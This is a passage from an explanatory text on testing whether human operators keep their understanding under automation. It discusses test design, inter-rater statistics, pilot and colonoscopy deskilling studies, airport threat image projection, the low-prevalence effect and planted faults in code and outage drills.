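The explanation has five links: (1) more coagulant makes the water more acidic, (2) storm water can neutralise little of the acid, (3) the coagulant forms clumps poorly in acidic water, (4) particles that do not clump stay in the water, and (5) the controller responds to the resulting cloudiness by adding more coagulant. The examiner should collect the prediction before handing out this question, because its wording reveals that an extra dose can do harm.

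The prediction item comes in two versions because an operator could pass a single version with a memorised rule. One shows readings from acidic storm water that has already had too much coagulant, and the other shows readings from equally cloudy water that can neutralise plenty of acid and has had too little. An operator who has learned only that extra coagulant is dangerous in a storm will get the second one wrong. With three possible answers to each version, requiring both to be correct also cuts the chance of passing by guessing from a third to a ninth. If all 20 operators guessed, about two would pass. Adding a second pair would cut each operator's chance to one in 81.

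For the sensor question, a good answer is to take a sample at the outlet and measure it with a hand-held meter. A cloudy sample means the sensor is wrong, and a clear one means the treatment is working. An operator who proposes checking the same reading on another screen gets no credit, because the reading would be normal in both cases.

The drawing is useful for finding out which connection an operator is missing, but its total score can hide the important one. The expert's drawing has seven arrows:

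- silt to cloudiness (plus)
- dose to clumping (plus)
- dose to acidity (plus)
- lime to acidity (minus)
- acidity to clumping (minus)
- clumping to cloudiness (minus)
- cloudiness to dose (plus, through the controller)

An operator who draws six of these arrows and nothing else scores 6/7, or 86%. If the missing arrow runs from dose to acidity, he still doesn't know why the storm is dangerous. The examiner should therefore check this arrow separately, whatever the total score.

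### Marking the answers

An expert's answer key may be wrong, since even experts can misunderstand their own process. The people who made Fogbank did not know which impurity theirs depended on. Where possible, the examiner should check the key against the plant. For the acid problem, she can run a jar test on water that neutralises little acid and see whether the water gets clearer and then cloudier again as the dose rises. She can check what the controller would do by running the readings through a copy of its software. If she cannot test an item, she can ask two or three experts to answer it independently and drop it if they disagree about the facts.

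The key should require no more detail than the job does. Bloomfield takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea that a simplified account can be "true enough" for its purpose, and can show what matters better than a complete one. An operator who writes that too much of the chemical sours the water, so the dirt stops sticking together, has given two of the five links in plain language and should get both points. An answer about water chemistry that never mentions the dose should get no points, however well written it is.

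Two people should mark every written answer independently. They need a key with examples of answers that just pass and just fail, and they should not see the operator's name or the date. Suppose they mark 20 explanations. Both pass 5 and both fail 11, and each passes 2 that the other fails. They agree on 16 out of 20, or 80%. But each passes 35% of the answers, so even if they marked at random at that rate they would agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or about 55%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

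kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The scorers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.545) / 0.455, or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is too low to rely on when an operator's result depends on one answer. The scorers should discuss the four disputed answers, rewrite the key where it was vague, and then mark a new batch to see whether they agree more often.

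The two scorers can also agree with each other perfectly while both become stricter over the years. Before the managers at the invented plant blame forgetting for the fall from twelve correct explanations of the acid problem to six, the scorers should mark the old answers again, mixed in with the new ones. If only eight of the original twelve still pass, stricter marking explains part of the decline.

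### Pausing a simulation

A different kind of test measures how well operators understand what is happening in the plant at a given moment. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The examiner pauses a simulation at a time the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions before resuming the simulation. The questions cover current values, what those values mean and what will happen next. At the invented plant, the examiner might ask how acidic the water is, whether the dose is unusually high for this river, and whether the water will go out of limits in the next half hour. The examiner can check most of the answers against the simulator's record.

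The pauses might disturb the operator, and the answers might be unreliable because they depend on memory. Endsley tested for both problems with fighter pilots in simulated combat. She found that the pauses had no measurable effect on the pilots' performance, and she saw no clear decline in their answers over the first five or six minutes of a pause. These results are reassuring for short sets of questions, but they come from one kind of simulator and don't rule out an effect in a control room. Researchers still disagree about how closely SAGAT scores track performance.

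These trials tested whether the technique measures situation awareness, which an operator can have without understanding the process. Questions about the future come closer to testing understanding, but he can answer many of them by extending a trend. If the water has been getting cloudier for two hours, he can safely guess that it will be cloudier in ten minutes. To predict what would happen if he cut the dose now, he needs to understand the process, because the trend on the screen does not show the effect of that change.

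The examiner can combine the two tests. After the usual questions, she turns the screens back on, so memory no longer matters, and asks for the prediction. If the operator did not know the acidity but predicts correctly once he can see it, he had lost track of the plant's state. If he knew every value and still gets the prediction wrong, he probably doesn't understand the process.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

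The main objection to questioning operators is that talking about a process and running it are different abilities. Bainbridge warned in a 1979 paper on process operators' verbal reports that what operators say may not match the thinking that guides their work. Skilled operators may be unable to put into words the knowledge they act on, and others may recite explanations they could not apply.

The psychologists Berry and Broadbent showed both halves of the objection in 1984. Their participants ran a simulated sugar factory, changing the size of the workforce to reach a target output. With practice they got better at controlling the factory, but no better at answering written questions about how it behaved. Teaching people how the factory worked improved their answers but not their control.

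Prediction items work fairly well for detecting operators who can recite an explanation without understanding it. Such operators may have memorised the explanation of the acid problem, but they still have to decide whether it applies to the readings in front of them, and they lose marks on the paired version if they apply it everywhere. The examiner can also change something the training never covered, such as the strength of the coagulant. Bloomfield, again following Elgin, also distinguishes reasoning with an account from reciting it.

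Prediction questions help the skilled operator less. She only has to say that the water will turn cloudier, not why, so the scoring rule records reasons separately. Ylikoski accepts that someone may be able to predict or control a thing without stating the principles behind it. But Berry and Broadbent asked how the factory would behave, and practice didn't improve those answers either. People may be able to use some of their know-how only at the controls, watching the trends move. Showing the operator moving trends instead of a printed table may help, but a poor written answer alone is not enough to conclude that she would mishandle the storm.

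An operator who predicts correctly but cannot explain why may be wrong when conditions change. A veteran may know from experience that the water "goes off" when the coagulant dose gets too high in a storm, and that is enough to run the plant safely as it is. If the supplier switches to a less acidic coagulant, she may go on expecting the old behaviour because she never knew that acid was the cause. The examiner can test this by asking her what the new chemical would do in the same storm. If she predicts well but cannot explain why, there is no reason to retrain her. If she predicts wrongly or cannot answer on paper, the next step is to test her on a simulator with the controller switched off.

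## Testing operators with the automation switched off

An unaided test measures how well someone does the job without a particular piece of automation. At the invented water-treatment plant, the examiner might run the storm on a simulator with the dosing controller off, and see whether Operator C reduces the dose and adds lime before the water goes out of limits. C has to notice the problem, work out the cause and act in time, so the test comes closer to a real failure than any written question. But a poor result can have causes other than lost understanding, and the examiner should design the test to rule out as many of them as possible.

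### Designing the test

The best time for the first test is before the automation is installed. The invented plant missed that chance with its dosing controller, so a test now can only serve as a baseline for later years. But if the managers plan to add a diagnosis assistant, a program that reads the sensors and names the likely fault, they can test all 20 operators beforehand. They can then give the assistant to ten chosen at random and make the other ten wait a year. The ten who wait are a comparison group with the same weather, staff changes and workload, so the change in their scores over the year shows how much scores would have changed without the assistant.

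The second test needs new cases, because operators who remember the first ones can repeat their answers. The new cases also have to be as hard as the old ones. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, graded faults by how many readings a person must check to identify them, and the plant could do the same. The examiner can cancel out any remaining difference in difficulty by preparing two sets of cases and having half of each group take set A first and the other half take set B first.

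Suppose set B is 10 points harder than set A, and the operators with the assistant have truly lost 15 points out of 100. Scores will fall by 25 points for those who took A first and by 5 for those who took B first, which averages to the true loss of 15. If the comparison group's scores fall by 5 points over the same year, perhaps because a dry summer gave everyone less practice, the managers can attribute only the other 10 points to the assistant. With ten operators in each group, even that 10-point difference could be due to chance.

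The examiner should switch off one named aid at a time. If the assistant and the dosing controller both go off, a poor score doesn't show which one the operator had come to depend on. Operators should also have exactly the information a real failure would leave them. If the assistant crashes, every sensor and trend graph still works, so hiding the graphs would make the test too hard. If the control computer fails, the screens go blank, so leaving them on would make the test too easy.

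The examiner should record speed as well as accuracy. In the storm, operators have two hours before cloudy water reaches the town, so an operator who takes three hours to find the right answer has failed. The examiner can log the time until the first correct action and how long the water stayed outside its limits, and can also use these figures to tell when an operator has become faster by checking less.

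### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues switched off several aids in turn. The 16 volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a full flight simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most had never used. A second pilot, working for the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

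The experimenters tested hand-flying in three set-ups. In one, the autopilot flew. In another, the pilots flew by hand while the flight director showed them where to steer and an automatic throttle controlled the engines. In the third, they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. The pilots made an error if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or off the course indicator's scale. Adding up the paper's counts gives these totals.

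| Errors per assignment | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 | 16 of 144 | 13 of 144 |
| Approach | Not flown | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 |
| Missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) | Not flown | 3 of 64 | 15 of 64 |

The pilots' hand-flying mostly held up, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The exception was the missed approach, the busiest phase. With only the basic instruments, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with two of 32 with the flight director. (One sentence in the paper gives these conditions the other way round, but the table and the surrounding discussion support this reading.)

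The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. They had all learned to navigate by radio beacons early in their careers, and none had practised it recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon, and all but one flew to it without difficulty. But four did not set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Four pilots missed a descent to an altitude they had just read off the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

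The pilots therefore remembered how to work the equipment, but they had trouble consulting the chart, keeping track of where they were and deciding what came next, tasks the computer usually did for them.

The experimenters also made instruments fail three times, after secretly disabling the system that would normally warn of such failures.

| Number of pilots, out of 16 | Altimeter lags | Heading indicator is wrong | All airspeed readings are wrong |
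|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Suffered the consequence | 12 left their altitude | 6 left their heading | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each failure, but many did not check it against the working instruments on the other side of the cockpit. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeter strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, 15 pilots diagnosed the problem correctly, but 15 triggered the stall warning, half of them at least four times and one 13 times. An examiner who recorded only the diagnosis would have given almost everyone full marks. Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest, perhaps because the training covered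 only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 20% of answers with the autopilot on and about 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76), but they did not fly less accurately by hand.

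Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their cognitive skills if they let their minds drift instead of following what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the correlations do not establish it. A pilot who was tired or bored that day might daydream and make mistakes without any long-term loss of skill. The first correlation is also imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83.

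The bigger limitation is that nobody had given these pilots the same test earlier in their careers. They reported thorough early training, but that does not show how well they could navigate then. The second pilot also stayed silent and so gave none of the help a real colleague would have offered. The experiment therefore shows what these pilots struggled to do unaided, but it is weaker evidence that their ability had declined.

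### Returning to manual control in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can include the baseline that the pilots lacked. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system, whose valves could stick or leak and whose sensors could fail. After four and a half hours of training and practice, the students returned on a second day for five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults, matched for type and difficulty.

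All 56 students worked by hand in the first block. In the next three blocks, one group of 14 continued by hand, and three other groups of 14 each used a different aid. The simplest aid named the fault. The second also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the most automated one carried out the steps itself once the student approved. In the last block, everyone worked by hand again.

The aids worked well while they were on. In the first block, the groups diagnosed 81% to 87% of faults correctly. Students who then received an aid reached almost 100%, compared with 91% for those who continued by hand. Students with the most highly automated aid took about 21 seconds to identify a fault, and those with the other two aids took about 28 seconds.

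Once the aids were gone, the students diagnosed faults no less accurately than in the first block, and faster, probably because of practice. The only sign of loss was in how well they kept the capsule's oxygen within limits during a fault. The students whose aids had left the repairs to them improved considerably at this between the first and last blocks, while those whose aid had done everything got slightly worse. A test that scored only correct diagnoses would have missed this difference.

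The researchers call this evidence weak, and the aided students had used their aids for only two hours. They were also beginners, so the most highly automated aid may have mainly stopped them from improving. The published test for return to manual work compares the aided groups only with one another, not with the students who worked by hand throughout, so it doesn't show how much better the aided students would have become without an aid.

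Earlier experiments produced conflicting results about how much automation is harmful. Manzey and colleagues cite several in which moderate automation helped people keep their skills and their awareness of the system. They also cite one by Lorenz and colleagues in which people with the most automated aid coped best after it failed, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the groups in that experiment worked under different time pressure, and practice had a strong effect, so the result is hard to interpret.

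### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of skill lost through AI use comes from colonoscopies on real patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Spotting a growth is a narrower ability than understanding how a system works, but measuring either one without the aid poses the same problem.

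*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

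The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of −6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6). A fall this large would be unlikely by chance alone. But the study compares two periods that differed in more than the arrival of AI.

The patients in the second period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men, in whom doctors find more adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause a six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. They could not fully adjust for why patients needed the examination, because no reason was recorded for 37% of them.

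Workload changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Patients from a waiting list may have had less urgent symptoms, and busier doctors may have spent less time examining the bowel. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

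The examinations with AI complicate the picture. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is less than the 28.4% they had managed before the AI arrived. An earlier analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight points. If the new patients simply had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen on days with and without AI, as it did. But it would also have fallen if the doctors had become less vigilant all the time and the AI had made up for only part of this. (After adjustment, the fall on AI days could be due to chance.)

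The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten a visual skill so quickly. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and the analysed data include only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI. Reduced effort would harm patients as much as forgetting would, but the doctors might have recovered as soon as someone pointed it out.

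Zhou (2025) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the paper does not say whether the trial had randomly assigned all of the later patients examined without AI. Even if it had, random assignment would make the later patients with and without AI comparable only to each other, not to the patients from the previous autumn. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

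Two details weaken the case further. The detection rate fell most, by 12.1 points, at the centre where it had been highest (39.7%), which may be partly regression to the mean. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), so the fall was in less advanced growths.

### Letters and later studies

In one of several letters the journal published about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill. If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. They think this shift is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods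 with the AI off. This is sensible advice whether or not the Polish doctors had lost any skill, because a combined figure could stay steady while unaided performance fell.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the damage could be greater for flat growths called sessile serrated lesions, which the Polish study left out of its detection rate. The researchers replied that this was possible, that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials are now needed to find out whether the effect is real.

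*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas after AI was introduced. It followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change when unaided.

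Three years is a much better test of lasting damage than three months. But the doctors who improved may have done so through ordinary experience, which the study can't rule out because it had no group of doctors who never used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, acknowledges that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also claims that the fall in the Polish study was largest among less experienced doctors, but the Polish paper does not report this.

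A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data. Doctors without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. But the patients were not randomly assigned, so remaining differences between the two groups could also explain the result. Either way, a detection rate that counts tiny and large adenomas equally can hide a change in what doctors are missing.

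The most useful follow-up so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

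| Share of examinations with a find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain in either group between the first phase and the last. The less experienced group's detection rate appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because three doctors with high detection rates did 41% of the group's examinations in the first phase and 71% in the last. Almost no change remained once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors. A plant that compares its operators' average scores from year to year could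 similarly mistake a change in who took the test for a change in skill.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, the rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as in Poland. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 after adjustment, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The two intervals overlap, although the studies counted different things.

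The arrangements also differed. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI after they had finished using it, whereas in Poland its availability depended on the date. A doctor who expects the AI back tomorrow may try less hard today than one who knows it is gone, but nobody has tested this explanation.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That seems fair, and the case for lasting harm to experienced doctors is currently weak. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then compare how both groups perform without it.

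### Simulator tests and live tests

The pilots took their test in a simulator, and the doctors' results came from their normal work. The invented plant could use either approach. As a compromise, the operator could write down the dose they would choose before seeing the controller's, while the controller continues to run the plant.

| | Simulator | Live plant, controller off | Live plant, controller still running |
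|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | The examiner can stage a storm, but only as well as the model reproduces the chemistry | Real water and equipment, but usually on a quiet day | Real readings, but the operator never sees what his own dose would have done |
| Cost | Building and updating the model, and time off shift | An extra operator to supervise | A few minutes per shift |
| Danger | None to the public | Water could go out of limits | Almost none, if the controller ignores the operator's answer |

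A simulator is the obvious choice for testing dangerous failures, which is why examiners also use simulators to test reactor operators. Live tests at the invented plant would nearly always take place when the river is clear, so, like Operator A's quiet mornings, they would reveal little about whether operators understand storms. But a simulator may be wrong about the conditions that matter. If its designers left out the link between dose and acidity, an operator who keeps adding coagulant will pass and learn the wrong lesson. The engineer should check the simulator's predictions for the storm against jar tests before using it to test operators.

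Live tests can also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. The accounting firm discovered its missing entries only after it withdrew its software, and a test designed by the same accountants would probably have left them out too. The plant can reduce the danger by switching off the controller for an hour on a calm day, with an experienced colleague present and a limit at which the controller comes back on.

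In medicine, even a routine live test may harm patients. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred with AI than without it. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, more patients would have adenomas missed on a day without AI. A hospital could instead have doctors review recorded examinations with the AI markings removed. This would test whether they recognise a growth when it is on the screen, but not whether they move the camera well enough to find it.

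None of these studies tested the same people both in a simulator and on the job, so they do not show how well simulator results predict results on the job. A plant that can afford both tests could give the same operators the same mild fault in each setting. If the scores agree, managers have more reason to trust the simulator on faults that are too dangerous to try in the real plant.

### When a test misleads

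Operators tested on unfamiliar equipment can seem to have lost skill. Casner and colleagues avoided this by setting up the simulator with the instruments that each pilot's airline used. Even so, an unusual combination of familiar aids seems to have caused trouble. During arrival, pilots missed 11 of 48 speed assignments when they steered by hand and left the throttle on automatic, compared with seven when they did everything themselves. The researchers suspect the automatic throttle, or the pilots' understanding of it, because pilots usually use it together with the autopilot. An examiner who tested only that combination might have blamed the pilots' hand-flying.

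At the invented plant, operators should therefore practise on the simulator with a quiet river before the test. The examiner can also add a task that the plant has never automated, such as starting a pump by hand. If Operator C gets worse at both dosing and starting the pump, the cause may be the simulator, poor eyesight or a bad day. If only the dosing gets worse, loss of knowledge becomes more likely.

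Low motivation is harder to detect. An operator who doesn't care about the test may do badly on it but well in a real storm. The pump task can reveal an operator who is careless about everything, but someone who thinks hand-dosing is pointless may try only on the pump. The examiner can explain why the test matters and offer a second attempt at a similar case the next day. A large improvement without any teaching in between suggests that the first attempt underestimated what the operator knew. High motivation can inflate results, because operators who know they are being watched may check every reading twice, which they would not do at four in the morning.

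Advance notice can hide a loss of understanding. Operators with two weeks' warning can reread the manual and ask the veteran about the acid problem. If Operator C fails an unannounced storm test but passes it after two weeks' notice, the failure shows what would probably happen if the controller failed tonight, and the pass shows that C can relearn the material quickly. An annual test on a fixed date shows only whether operators can relearn. Managers can tell operators that a test will take place within the next three months without naming the day, which is fairer than a complete surprise and still leaves little reason to cram.

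Repeated testing can also hide a loss, because each test gives operators practice. A yearly simulator run would give an operator at the hypothetical plant ten times as much experience of faults as the job does. That is good for the plant, but the scores would no longer show what happens to operators who don't practice. The managers could leave five randomly chosen operators out of the test each year and test them the next, to see how much operators forget when they miss a year.

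## Planting faults and running surprise drills

Operators usually look for faults more carefully during a test than on an ordinary night shift. But managers of the hypothetical water-treatment plant can't learn much by waiting for real faults, because only 2 disturbances a year reach the operators. Instead, they can have an examiner insert a known error or a simulated failure into normal work and record whether the operator notices it, finds the cause and chooses the right response. Unlike an unaided test, this measures how operators perform with the automation on.

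### Fictitious threats in airport baggage

Airport X-ray screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in passengers' bags, and hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, or TIP, which works like this:

1. The software selects about 1–4% of bags and adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to each, at a random position. The bag itself has not changed.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
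3. The system immediately tells the screener whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
4. If the screener does not respond in time, a message says that they missed a fictitious item.

Screeners are scored on their hit rate, the share of fictitious items they detect. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

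It takes a lot of planted items to score one person fairly, because one screener may happen to get easier images than another. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport, where the software added threats to 2.9% of bags. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. If a score has reliability *r*, a score from *k* times as many images has reliability

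*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, and twice as many would give about 0.82. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when most screeners were detecting nearly everything and their scores differed less. By then, 82% of screeners had not seen enough images for a reliability of 0.8.

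If the invented plant gave each operator one planted fault a month, collecting 93 per person would take nearly eight years. The plant may need a different number, depending on how much its operators vary. But a plant this small should use planted faults to find out what the group can do, not to rank operators.

TIP scores partly predict how well screeners detect real threats. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. An otherwise average screener with a TIP score one standard deviation above average would be expected to find about 85%. But hit rates were higher in TIP than in these covert tests, so a screener who detects 90% of fictitious threats will probably detect a smaller share of real ones. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one data set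 and none in another.

The TIP data also lacked a usable count of false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. As Gan and Gan point out, someone who rejects everything would appear to detect every threat. Some systems for checked baggage avoid this problem by inserting pre-recorded images of whole bags, including harmless ones. The invented plant should also record how often operators report a fault when there isn't one.

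### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

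The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session, where half the cases were cancers. If the hospital had tested them only in that session, it would have overestimated how many cancers they find on an ordinary day.

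The rarity of a target seems to affect people's willingness to report it more than their ability to recognise it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity (d′), or how well they distinguished targets from other items, did not reliably change. The size of the shift in willingness to report is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results included enough data to use. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to people's thoughts drifting from the task.

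An operator who misses a planted fault may still understand it. After a miss, the examiner should point to the relevant reading and ask what it means. If the operator then diagnoses the fault, the problem was attention or willingness to speak up, and technical training, such as a course in water chemistry, would not help.

Planting faults can also make people more vigilant, which complicates the measurement. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 25 of them. For about half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the originals and told the students after each extra display whether they had found the T. These students found more of the original Ts, but the additions had also raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

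In another of their experiments, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa. In a version that planted one letter more often than the other, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more common letter. The improvement seems to come from expecting more targets, not from the feedback itself.

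A hit rate from a week full of planted faults can therefore overstate how vigilant operators are in a normal week. TIP partly avoids this by running permanently at a low rate, so any extra vigilance it causes is part of the normal working day. But that extra vigilance may be small or limited to the planted threats. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

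In most of these experiments, people search still images, while faults in a control room can develop over hours. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older studies, in which people watched for brief signals, also suggest that people are more likely to miss rare items. The effect probably occurs in control rooms too, but the miss rates from image searches are not a reliable estimate of how large it is there.

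### Planted defects in code

A software team can plant a defect in a change awaiting review. At the invented plant, Ana could remove the check that stops the control software from washing two filters at once, then send the change to Ben. The release system blocks the change from reaching the running software even if he approves it. If he objects, Ana asks him what would have gone wrong. Ben might notice the missing check because the old version had one, without knowing what it was for, so this question tests his understanding better than the objection does.

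Planted defects can also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose a team plants ten defects, and its reviewers find six of them along with nine real ones. If planted and real defects are equally hard to find, the reviewers have found about 60% of the real ones, which implies a total of 15, with six still undetected. But if the planted defects were easier to find and the reviewers found only 30% of the real ones, the total is 30 and 21 remain. Gan and Gan similarly point out that planted errors only measure how well reviewers detect the kinds of error someone chose to plant.

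The team should agree beforehand to planted faults and surprise drills. In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had sent them deliberately flawed changes without permission. The maintainers had spent unpaid time reviewing the flawed changes and could no longer assume that the university's other contributions were honest.

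### What an outage drill tests

Engineers also plant faults to test software itself, a practice called fault injection. They might cut a network connection or fill a disk. Netflix's program Chaos Monkey shuts down servers at random during working hours to check that the service keeps running. If it does, the engineers learn that their system can survive the loss of a server, but not whether they could diagnose the fault themselves.

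Google's disaster-recovery tests, known as DiRT, try to cover both the technology and the people who run it. In *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described exercises lasting several days in which staff broke live systems and kept key experts and leaders from taking part. A drill like this can still reveal a lot about the technology and very little about the people, or the reverse.

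| What happens | What it shows about the system | What it shows about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The backup takes over by itself | The backup works | Nothing |
| The engineer follows the written instructions and restores the service | The instructions cover this fault | They can find and follow instructions |
| The instructions are wrong, but the engineer works out why and restores the service | The instructions need correcting | They probably understand this part of the system |
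| The engineer finds the cause but does not have the password needed to fix it | The access arrangements do not work | They can diagnose the fault |
| The engineer restarts everything until the service returns | It can recover after a restart | They may not know what was wrong |

Recovery time would not distinguish these cases. The examiner has to record the engineer's diagnosis before the service is restored, because the recovery may reveal the answer.

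### Removing the person who knows most

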